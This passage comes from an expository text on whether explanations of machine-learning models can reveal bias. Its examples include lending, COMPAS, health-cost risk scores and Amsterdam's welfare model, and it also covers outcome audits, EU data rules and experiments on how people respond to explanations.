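Here θ stands for the numbers that training adjusted, such as the weights, *n* is the number of records, and *z* is the record in question. *L* is the model's error on that record, and its gradient ∇*L* measures how the error changes as the weights change. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the average error over all the records rises as the weights move away from their best values. *F* is the result under study, such as the applicant's score, and ∇*F* measures how that result changes as the weights change. The formula calculates how far the record shifts the weights, which is less where the average error rises more sharply, and converts that shift into a change in the score.

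Suppose a very simple model scores the applicant by the percentage of similar past borrowers who repaid. If two of ten repaid, she scores 20. With squared error, the formula gives an increase of 20/10 = 2 points for removing one borrower who defaulted, which raises her score to 22. This is close to the exact answer of two out of nine, or 22.2. But adding up the influence of five defaulters gives a score of 30, while the exact answer is two out of five, or 40, which would get her the loan. The estimate is too low because it treats each removal as if all the other records were still there. Pradhan and colleagues therefore use a more elaborate version for groups of records that accounts for correlations between the records.

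The program Gopher measures bias as the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions. It searches the training data for sets of records that fit a short description, such as women aged 45 or over. It estimates how much the gap would shrink without each set and ranks the sets by the reduction per record. In German credit data, women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the records, and retraining the model without them reduced the gap between older and younger people by 55.2%.

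An investigator can use that result to decide where to look, but it doesn't show whether anything is wrong. Most of the older people's records that Gopher picked out were labeled low credit risk. If those people did repay their loans, deleting their records would make the data less accurate.

Data on police stops in New York provide a clearer example of past discrimination recorded as fact. The label records whether officers frisked a person they stopped, so a model trained on it predicts what the police did, not what they should have done. The records that Gopher identified included white people who appeared to be sizing up a victim but whom officers did not frisk, and black people whom officers frisked although they did not fit a relevant description. A reader can recognise the discrimination because the records include the circumstances that should have mattered.

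The formula requires an error measure that changes smoothly as the weights change, so it does not work for the lender's decision trees. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) presents a similar method for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The method uses techniques for removing the effect of records from a trained model.

Large neural networks are more difficult. The matrix *H* has a row and a column for every weight, so it has about 146 million entries for a network with 12,100 weights and 10¹⁸ for one with a billion. Programs can avoid writing out the whole matrix, but the formula also assumes that the error has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Deep networks break this assumption, so the estimates for them can be inaccurate.

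Pradhan and colleagues' method, Gopher, greatly underestimated the effect of removing records from the income data, even for a tiny network with a single layer of ten units. Married people made up about 47% of the data, and removing them would have almost closed the gap between men and women, but Gopher did not include them in its top three sets. The researchers attribute this to the ranking, which favours small sets. The underestimates may also be to blame, because removing married people had a larger measured effect per record than removing any of the listed sets.

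In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) worked around the problem by training a simpler model to imitate each of their networks and calculating influence for the imitation. The outputs of the two models were fairly close, with a correlation of 0.87, but the resulting explanation describes the imitation, which nobody uses.

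### Planted faults

Researchers can plant faults in training data to measure how many go undetected, which success stories do not show. Pradhan and colleagues added corrupted records designed to make a model less fair. A standard program for detecting unusual records found none of them, because they looked like the rest of the data. When the researchers sorted the data into clusters and ranked these by estimated influence, the top two clusters contained almost 70% of the corrupted records.

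Adebayo and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people can find a fault, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, where the task was to judge bone age, they added a hospital tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty. Other versions of the training data had a striped pattern or a blurred background instead of the tag. To check whether a model relied on the planted signal, they added the signal to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with it. They called a model faulty if this happened in more than 85% of cases, and sound if it happened in fewer than 10% for every signal and class.

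Researchers have evaluated heatmaps, lists of the most influential training images, and concept tests as ways to reveal bias in training data. A concept test measures how strongly a prediction depends on an idea the user defines with example images, such as pictures containing hospital tags.

Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image. But they also tended to highlight it when the model was sound and did not rely on the tag, so an engineer could easily have rejected a good model. When the image had no tag, heatmaps did not clearly show that the model was faulty. None of the heatmap methods reliably exposed the blur, even to someone who knew about it. The concept test gave fewer false alarms, but it detected the tag only if the user thought to test for tags.

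The researchers then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed models with the help of explanations. About half of them had trained a model before. Some participants received a warning about possible irrelevant signals and others did not. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
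|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept tests | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept tests rejected the faulty model. Heatmaps helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the faulty model 3, a point lower than people who saw only predictions did. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital or lender would probably still use a model that its reviewers were unsure about. People who saw influential training images rated both the faulty and the sound model 3, so the images did not help them tell the two apart.

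*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on faults the user does not know about, and argues, more hopefully, that some may be effective at detecting them. This could be compatible with the results above, because an explanation may contain a clue that people overlook. For example, people missed the blue padding in the heatmaps, but a program found it. Programs can also miss faults, however. Adebayo and colleagues note that one method for discovering concepts automatically would find a tag, because it divides images into segments, but not a blur.

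Adebayo and colleagues tested only image classifiers. The lender's features already have names, which should make some faults easier to notice, but people could still miss a pattern that involves several features at once.

### Recognising a fault

The asthma rule and the source tag were easy to describe, and the people who saw them knew enough to be suspicious. Questioning the asthma rule took medical knowledge, but questioning the source tag only required knowing what a horse looks like. The blur and the padding were much harder to find because few people would think to look for them. The bias against non-Dutch applicants was also much harder to find because it did not correspond to any one feature.

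A lender is more likely to find bias in its training data if it shows the model's curves to people who know its customers and its history. Caruana advises readers to watch for jumps at round numbers, which he says almost always reflect human or policy effects. Adebayo and colleagues recommend testing a suspected signal by examining cases that contain it and explaining the outcome associated with it. If reviewers suspect that the model penalises a particular kind of job contract, the lender should explain the model's refusals of applicants with that contract, then change the contract type in their records and rerun the model.

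The refused applicant cannot do this with one letter. But suppose a factory in her town closed in 2021, and many of its workers fell behind on their loans before finding new jobs and repaying in full. If the lender labels anyone who fell 90 days behind as a bad borrower, the model will treat their temporary trouble as a sign of unreliability. A loan officer who remembers the closure might recognise this in the curve for length of employment, where a newly hired engineer would see nothing odd.

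## Why explanations can miss unfair treatment of groups

A loan officer could recognise the factory closure because it distorted the curve of one feature. In other cases every feature looks reasonable and every explanation is true, and the unfairness appears only when someone counts the decisions by group.

Suppose a town has two districts, north and south, and two ethnic groups, A and B. From each group, 500 people apply for a loan. The lender's model approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south. In both districts and both groups, 70% of applicants would repay.

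| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the north (approved) | 400 | 100 |
| Live in the south (refused) | 100 | 400 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 20% |
| Would repay | 350 | 350 |
| Would repay but refused | 70 (20%) | 280 (80%) |

The lender truthfully tells a refused applicant from group B that her postcode decided the outcome. A counterfactual explanation, that she would have got the loan with a northern address, would also be true. The model never receives anyone's group, so an explanation of its decisions gives group an attribution of zero. Yet the lender refuses people in group B four times as often as people in group A. It cannot justify this difference by risk, because people in the south repay just as often as people in the north.

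She could not have learned of the gap from her letter, however carefully the lender wrote it. If both groups were spread evenly over the two districts, the model would approve half of each group, and every refused applicant would get the same letter. The outcome is unequal because of who lives where, and an explanation of one decision doesn't include that. Someone has to compare outcomes by group, using a measure that shows the problem. Among approved borrowers, 70% repay in each group, so a lender that published only this figure would look fair.

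### Fairness through unawareness

"Fairness through unawareness" is the idea that a model is fair if it does not use protected attributes. People apply this idea to explanations when they treat a low attribution to sex or ethnicity as a sign of fairness. Deck and colleagues cite work that took low attribution as a guarantee of equal approval rates, which they call a misconception. Pi (2023), in *Beyond XAI*, similarly objects that these checks look for protected features in the model's reasoning when the bias may be in the data.

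The postcode model shows that a low attribution to ethnicity does not prove group fairness, and a model can also be fair to groups when that attribution is high. Suppose the lender gives the model each applicant's group, and the model approves members of A only if they live in the north and members of B only if they live in the south. It now approves 400 people from each group, or 80%, and refuses 20% of the creditworthy people in each. But changing anyone's group would reverse the decision, and SHAP would assign half of every result to ethnicity.

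There can be good reasons for a model to use a protected attribute. Suppose students who can afford to retake an entrance exam score 10 points higher than equally able students who cannot. If one group is poorer than another, the same score indicates more ability in the poorer group, and a model that uses group membership can adjust for this. Deck and colleagues warn that ignoring such differences can leave a model with the pattern that fits the majority. They also cite Reuben Binns's point that leaving out protected attributes assumes differences between groups come from personal choices rather than injustice. A high attribution to ethnicity could therefore mean either that a model discriminates or that it corrects for a disadvantage, though the law may forbid that correction.

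Sonna and Grastien try to make explanations expose proxies. They define an explanation as a minimal set of the applicant's features that guarantees the decision, and check which real people have those features. In their German credit example, no single woman applies for a car loan, so an explanation that contains "single" and "car loan" fits only men and counts as proxy discrimination. They also prove that where such a proxy exists, two models can treat every real person identically even though only one of them depends on a protected attribute such as gender.

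But their definition requires the features to determine the person's group with certainty. Since 100 members of group B live in the north, living there doesn't determine a person's group. "Lives in the north" would therefore pass the test, even though the model approves 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

### COMPAS and the choice of measure

Comparing outcomes by group requires choosing which outcomes to compare. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case, had rated 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both measures were reasonable, but COMPAS could hardly have satisfied both.

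The reason is that the base rates differ, meaning that the predicted outcome is more common in one group. In the COMPAS data that Barach uses, 52.3% of black defendants and 39.1% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose that a tool identifies 65% of the people who will reoffend in each group, and that 65% of those it rates high risk in each group do reoffend. For every 1,000 defendants this gives:

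| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 523 | 391 |
| Reoffend and rated high risk | 340 | 254 |
| Do not reoffend but rated high risk | 183 | 137 |
| Do not reoffend | 477 | 609 |
| Share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool rates high risk | 38% | 22% |

The tool treats the groups identically by two measures and very differently by a third. The general rule is

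false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

where *p* is the base rate, *v* is the share of high-risk ratings that turn out right, and *t* is the share of reoffenders the tool identifies. If *v* and *t* are equal across groups, the false alarm rate must be higher wherever *p* is higher. A designer could equalise the false alarms at 22% and keep *t* at 65%, but then a high-risk rating would be right for 76% of black defendants and 65% of white ones. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool raises no false alarms.

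An explanation cannot settle which measure of fairness should apply. A defendant who would not have reoffended has most to fear from being wrongly labelled high risk, while a judge wants a given score to indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. An explanation that cites age and earlier arrests is equally true whichever measure one prefers. Even the three-rule replacement for COMPAS faces this conflict between measures, because the conflict depends on predictions and outcomes, not on how simple the model is.

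The base rates are also open to dispute. They count new arrests, so if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the 13-point difference comes from policing.

### Health costs as a label

Many American health systems use risk scores to select patients for programmes that offer extra nurses and appointments to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

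According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the algorithm specifically excluded race. It used age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs from the previous year. Yet at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score (4.8 versus 3.8).

This happened because the developers wanted to predict who would need care, but the label they trained the algorithm to predict was each patient's cost. Because Black patients have worse access to care, the health system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients. Black patients in the sample had 58% more active illnesses on average (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). An algorithm that predicts costs accurately for both groups will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

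A faithful explanation of a sick Black patient's low score might be that her costs were low in the previous year. Her doctor would probably see nothing odd in that, since a person with low costs is often healthy. A process explanation that included the label would have given a reader more to object to. But measuring the harm required comparing scores with actual illness by race. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who qualify for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

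They took the result to the manufacturer, which confirmed it in data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth. Together they tried a label that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of chronic conditions, and this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, was about as open to inspection as such a system gets. Besides leaving out nationality and gender, the city had tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, according to the Pulitzer Center. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the original version:

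| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, both correctly and incorrectly, but its flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that reviewers considered 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. These base rates are uncertain because the reviewers' judgements were partly subjective. When base rates differ, all four measures could be equal across the groups only if the model never flagged anyone wrongly, and it would then have to miss more of the non-Dutch applications that warranted investigation.

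The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. This was a political choice that could not be derived from the model's curves. Reweighting the training data nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on that measure. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap also widened.

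Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. A model that wrongly flags some people cannot treat groups equally on every measure at once, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together.

Being able to read the model was of limited help when the bias reversed in the live pilot. Lighthouse Reports could explain the excess flags by a threshold that the city had probably set too low for a population with far fewer suspicious cases than the training data, but it found the reversal harder to explain. In *Researchworthiness*, its Algorithm Register entry for the model, the city still claims that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city reached that finding before the pilot, and the entry, last changed in September 2025, omits the pilot's results.

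### Explanations as bias detectors

Explanations are better at detecting a different kind of unfairness, in which a single decision depends on a protected attribute mentioned in the input. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested this on language models that detect hate speech in online comments. They took comments that mention a race, gender or religion, replaced the word with one for another group, and measured how much the model's confidence changed. Then they checked whether 16 variants of explanation methods gave the identity words higher attributions in comments where the swap changed the confidence more.

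The best variants did this fairly reliably. The researchers used one of them to divide a model's judgements of comments about race into two halves. The swap changed the model's confidence by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with the higher attributions, and by 0.09 in the other half. However, the attribution and the swap test both measure how the output responds to the same word, so their agreement is unsurprising.

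The explanations were less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. None of the variants consistently did as well as averaging the effect of the swaps on a sample of comments, which often takes less computing. For differences in error rates between groups, explanations ranked the models no better than chance. But differences measured on one sample did not reliably predict those on another either, so noisy data may explain some of the failure.

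In one result, the two kinds of fairness moved in opposite directions. The researchers trained a model on extra copies of comments in which they had swapped the groups, a common way to make a model ignore identity. The average effect of a race swap fell from 3.17 points to 0.50, so an auditor who looked only at explanations or swaps would have approved of the change. But the gap in the share of hate speech the model missed, between comments mentioning black people and comments mentioning white people, rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

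Explanations did help during training. Wang and colleagues penalized models for relying on identity words, which substantially reduced the gap in missed hate speech for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. They set the penalty's strength by measuring accuracy and fairness on separate data, so the method still depended on comparing outcomes.

### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

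Evidence this mixed does not support the general statements that many researchers make. Deck and colleagues, who screened 1,003 records and followed citations to arrive at their 175 articles, raise objections to each of the seven types of claim:

| Claim about explanations | A main objection |
|---|---|
| They help achieve fairness | Fairness has several meanings, and some conflict |
| They let people report on fairness | A low attribution does not establish equal rates |
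| They let people analyse the sources of unfairness | The analysis depends on unstated views of what is unfair |
| They let people reduce unfairness | Removing information about groups can make it worse |
| They inform people's judgement of fairness | They can mislead, with or without intent |
| They make systems seem fairer | People may come to trust an unfair system |
| They let people apply their own idea of fairness | They often lack the information people need for this |

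The objections to the last three claims are about how people react to explanations, which experiments can test. Most of the other objections rest on the difference between how a model uses features and how it affects groups.

Explanations are much better suited to checking procedural fairness. The model that approved A only in the north and B only in the south had equal approval and error rates, so it would pass an audit of outcomes. But an explanation of almost any of its decisions would expose it, because ethnicity would appear among the reasons. Explanations would also expose a model that refuses people because of something irrelevant or a corrupted entry in their files, which an audit of outcomes would miss if this happened equally often in every group. An applicant refused for a bad reason has grounds for complaint even if the lender refuses other applicants for bad reasons just as often.

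In 1980, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal listed six criteria for a fair procedure: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representation of the people affected, suppression of bias, and a way to correct mistakes. Deck and colleagues think explanations can sometimes help suppress bias, while ethicality and correction need other measures, such as an appeal process. This seems to underrate explanations a little, because someone who knows the reasons for two decisions can also judge whether they are consistent, and an applicant can hardly correct a mistake she does not know about.

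The case for explanations is weaker when they are computed after the fact. LIME and SHAP describe how outputs respond to inputs, so they reveal little about the procedure itself. The company also chooses what to disclose. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment that found that providers have an incentive to pick the explanation least likely to reveal unfair treatment. They cite another in which researchers altered a model so that its protected features received lower attributions while its treatment of groups became less fair.

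An auditor does not need explanations to find out whether the lender treats groups unequally, and some researchers conclude that auditors do not need them at all. But an explanation would help her get the lender to stop, because for that she also needs to know that postcode is responsible.

### Outcome audits and data on protected attributes

An outcome audit starts with a list of decisions and the group each person belongs to. The auditor calculates each group's approval rate and, where the data allow, its error rates, then checks whether a legitimate difference, such as repayment, explains any gap between groups. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools that reports each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning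 sign. In the postcode example the ratio is 20/80, or 0.25.

To measure error rates, the lender would have to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accept the losses, because it would otherwise never learn whether they would have repaid. Amsterdam had an easier task because its experts could reinvestigate the applications the model had flagged. They did this before the pilot, with no consequences for the applicants.

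Unfair treatment is also hard to detect in small groups. If a lender approves half of all applicants regardless of group, and an auditor sees only 20 people from each group, the groups' approval rates can easily differ by 16 percentage points by chance. The problem gets worse when the auditor looks at combinations of characteristics. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart warned Amsterdam that a model corrected for migration background might still discriminate against women with a migration background. The city's pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Dividing them by two sexes, five age bands and six backgrounds would make 60 combinations, with about 27 applications in each on average.

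Above all, the auditor has to know who belongs to which group. If the lender has no record of ethnicity, she might guess it from where people live, but in the postcode example this would put everyone in the north in group A and everyone in the south in group B. She would report approval rates of 100% and 0%, when the true rates are 80% and 20%. A guess based on surnames might instead hide most of the gap. If a lender deletes ethnicity from its files in an effort to be fair, it becomes much harder to check whether its decisions treat groups fairly.

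European data protection law forbids using data on ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Sex and age are not on that list, so the lender can already compare men with women. The AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to use the restricted data for bias testing where strictly necessary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, widened this permission by adding Article 4a to the Act.

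According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Article 4a extends the permission to anyone who provides or deploys an AI system or model of any kind. The use must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. The article has applied since the amending law took effect in late July 2026. The lender in the postcode example would have a good argument that its use is strictly necessary, because nothing else in its files can show the gap.

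But the paragraph extending this permission "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction", so a company that expects an embarrassing result can decide not to test for bias. The AI Act does require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but that duty has been postponed to December 2027 or later. Article 4a also doesn't require applicants to reveal their ethnicity, and some will understandably refuse to tell a lender.

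The safeguards in the original rule for high-risk systems carry over. Before using sensitive data, an organisation must establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and it may not give other parties access to them. This last condition protects applicants but makes independent audits harder.

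The arrangement in Amsterdam suggests a way round this. Lighthouse Reports designed tests, and the city ran them and shared only the totals, broken down by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood. The journalists had to trust the city to report the totals honestly, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Still, the journalists could check the city's claims about fairness without seeing anyone's file.

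### Methods that combine an audit with an explanation

Two methods from 2026 try to show where a gap between groups comes from as well as how large it is.

Barach flags each decision that changes when he resets the protected attributes and their known proxies to the advantaged group's values, which takes only two runs of the model per decision. In his test with census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score uncovered 55% of the people whom the model had rejected because of those attributes. Reviewing people because they belonged to a disadvantaged group uncovered only 6% for the same effort.

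For each flagged decision, the program also lists the attributes responsible. One candidate scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 after the reset. The program attributed 9.83 points of the difference to her sex, 7.16 to her age and 4.52 to her race. These add up to about 21.5 points, little more than half of the actual change. The total falls short because the program calculates its explanations with a linear approximation of the model, which makes them less reliable than the flags.

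Correcting every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449, which is still far below 0.8. Education and working hours, which Barach treats as legitimate qualifications, are correlated with sex and accounted for much of the remaining gap. With the COMPAS data, resetting race changed the scores of black defendants by only 1.21 points on average, although his model gave them favourable decisions 27 percentage points less often. The individual changes here match the group disparity only in direction, although Barach presents such changes as adding up to it.

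Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, start from the groups instead. Their auditor compares the model's decisions across people from different groups and learns where in the population those decisions diverge, without having to reconstruct the model. The quantity under audit is the largest difference in average output between any two groups:

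μ = max over groups *i*, *j*: E[*h*(*X*) | group *i*] − E[*h*(*X*) | group *j*]

Here *h*(*X*) is the model's decision about a person, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. In the postcode example, suppose the auditor draws one person at random from each group. In 64% of such pairs the model approves only the member of A (0.8 × 0.8), and in 4% only the member of B (0.2 × 0.2). The difference is 60 percentage points, which equals the gap in approval rates. In nearly all the unequal pairs, the member of A is from the north and the member of B is from the south. The comparison thus measures the gap and points to the district as its source.

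Companies fear that auditors will copy their models, but Ajarra and Basu show that choosing a limited set of comparisons that would identify the model is, in general, computationally very hard. A version of the method also works when the company falsifies some of the comparisons, as long as the chance of falsification stays below one half.

| | Barach | Ajarra and Basu |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Decisions that protected attributes or proxies changed, with reasons | The largest gap between groups and where it arises |
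| Information needed | A list of protected attributes and proxies | Each person's group and a pool of realistic cases |
| Postcode example | All 500 refusals if postcode is on the list, none if it is not | A gap of 60 points, concentrated between north and south |

Barach's method can help an employer or lender decide which rejections to reopen, but only if someone already suspects the right proxies. Ajarra and Basu's method can find a proxy nobody suspected, but it doesn't show why an individual applicant was refused. It also measures only the gap in decisions. It would report the same 60 points even if people in the south hardly ever repaid their loans, so the auditor would need the repayment records to tell whether repayment explained the gap.

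## What people do with explanations

An audit or an explanation has an effect only when someone acts on it. A regulator or a member of the public may use an explanation to judge whether the lender's model is fair. A loan officer may use it to decide whether to overrule a score, and a refused applicant may use it to appeal or to improve her chances. Researchers have run experiments on all of these uses, but mostly with online participants who were paid a few dollars and had no loan at stake.

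### Judging whether a model is fair

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers to judge predictions of reoffending. They trained a simple linear model on the COMPAS data, which made it count being African American against a defendant. They then trained another version on data they had adjusted so that race had almost no weight. Each participant saw six defendants and rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7. For two of the six, changing the defendant's race would have reversed the original model's prediction. Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation:

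| Style | Content |
|---|---|
| Influence | How heavily the model weighs each feature |
| Demographic | How often past defendants of the same age, race and so on had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Which changes to this defendant's record would reverse the prediction |
| Case-based | How many past defendants with the same record had the predicted outcome |

Participants rated the adjusted model as fairer and gave lower ratings to the predictions that depended on race. This difference was largest with sensitivity explanations, a kind of counterfactual, which stated that a white defendant with the same record would have got a different prediction. Influence explanations were less effective because they were the same for every defendant, so readers had to work out for themselves when race had changed the prediction.

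Participants' ratings depended heavily on their existing attitudes. About a third considered it fair or neutral to use race in predicting crime. This group rated the original model no lower than the adjusted one, and being told that race had decided a case did not trouble them. People who already trusted machine learning gave higher ratings in general, especially when the explanation described the whole model. The ranking of the explanation styles is tentative, because only 20 people saw each combination of model and style and several comparisons were only marginally significant. The influence of attitudes is easier to believe, since people can learn from an explanation that a model used race and still not object.

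The model in this experiment used race openly, while a lender's model is more likely to use a proxy such as postcode. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared the two situations. Explanations helped people notice direct bias but not bias through a proxy. In both situations, people who saw explanations tended to agree more with the biased model. Telling participants about the model's bias and the proxy's correlation with the protected attribute helped them when the bias came through a proxy. A lender could easily add such a warning, but it would first need to audit its model's decisions by group to know what to write.

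### Explanations that make a system seem fairer

An explanation can also improve people's opinion of a system without changing any of its decisions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) built two models that read short online biographies and guessed whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The models gave the same answers for all 14 biographies in the experiment, including the same mistakes. Some of the 600 participants saw explanations that highlighted job-related words such as "research", others saw explanations that highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "dance", and a third group saw no explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the model's fairness at 3.53 on average when the highlighted words were job-related and 2.54 when they were gendered.

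The participants' reaction was reasonable, because guessing someone's job from the word "husband" is a worse procedure even if the answers are the same. But a company could exploit it by choosing an explanation that hides the use of gender. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues, which found that even explanations with no information about the system could produce similar levels of trust to real ones.

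People's opinions of a system also depend on the result they get. Deck and colleagues cite a study in which people tended to consider a system fair if its output was favourable, almost regardless of how its decisions were explained. In another study they cite, people's fairness ratings fell when explanations helped them understand that the outcomes were biased. A good explanation of an unfair system should have this effect, so customer satisfaction is the wrong measure of a lender's explanations.

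People who like an explanation may not have understood it. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, first without an explanation and then with one of three kinds. All three kinds raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The managers also had to say whether five statements about the dashboard were true, false or impossible to determine. These are their average numbers of correct answers before and after they saw the explanation, grouped by how much they said they knew about AI:

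| Explanation | Low knowledge | Medium knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

The ranking criteria made every group worse at reading the dashboard. The only significant improvement was in a group that had started unusually low, so part of that improvement may be chance. Counterfactuals significantly lowered the scores of the managers who knew least about AI, even though researchers often recommend this kind of explanation for laypeople. But the test covered facts such as which candidate had more suitable skills. It didn't measure whether a rejected candidate could use a counterfactual to improve her application.

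### Staff who decide with AI advice

A loan officer who sees an explanation of a score should ideally overrule the model when it is wrong and accept its advice when it is right. Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether explanations help people do this by asking participants to decide for themselves whether each of 14 people was a professor or a teacher, with a bonus for correct answers. The AI was right about 8 of the 14 (57%). Participants were right 59.5% of the time when they saw no explanation, 56.9% when the explanation showed job-related words, and 58.0% when it showed gendered words. These differences were not statistically significant.

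The explanations changed which advice people rejected. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article about the study, that participants who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI than those who saw job-related words. Participants who considered the AI least fair overruled it 52% of the time, compared with 31% for those who considered it fairest. Those who considered it least fair overruled more of both the good and the bad advice, in about the same proportion.

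Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the male ones. Explanations that featured gendered words halved this gap, from 19.3 points to 9.7. Participants mistook fewer women and more men for teachers, which made their errors more equal but their decisions no more accurate. Explanations that featured job-related words widened the gap. A loan officer might likewise overrule a score when the explanation mentions sex but accept it when the explanation mentions only income, whether or not the score is right. Someone who reacts this way would not correct cases like the hospital algorithm, because past costs look like a legitimate reason.

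Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had found explanations made people's decisions more accurate, but only where the AI alone outperformed the people it was helping. Those people could have done even better by accepting all of the AI's suggestions. The researchers therefore recruited 1,626 people for tasks on which humans and the AI were about equally good: judging whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test.

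On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Adding an explanation gave 88%, not a significant difference. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations that argued for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, they raised accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to spot. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews either.

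Average accuracy can hide this kind of harm. Suppose an AI is right in 84% of cases, and explanations raise reviewers' accuracy by 1 percentage point in those cases but lower it by 5 points in the other 16%. Overall, the gain of 0.84 points and the loss of 0.80 almost cancel out. But the loss falls on the people the AI has misjudged, whom human review is supposed to protect.

Some explanations reduce over-reliance, the habit of accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) used mazes of varying difficulty and found that people relied on wrong advice less when an explanation made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze themselves. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviewed earlier experiments and argued that explanations rarely help people do better than the AI because they rarely let people verify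 its answer. Anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by following it, but a loan officer has no comparable way to check a prediction that someone will default next year, even with a perfect list of the model's reasons. She can check whether a missed payment in the file really happened, so explanations are probably most useful to her for finding factual errors.

### Recent experiments on lending, hiring and parole

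*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 306 people to decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. Some could explore its reasoning on a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals and other explanations, while others could ask about it in a chat. Both groups relied too much on the AI, and chats that used a large language model made this worse. The researchers suspect that interactive explanations make people think they understand the system better than they do. The experiment also suggests that making officers record a provisional decision first does not reliably protect them from bad advice, though it is useful for measuring a score's influence.

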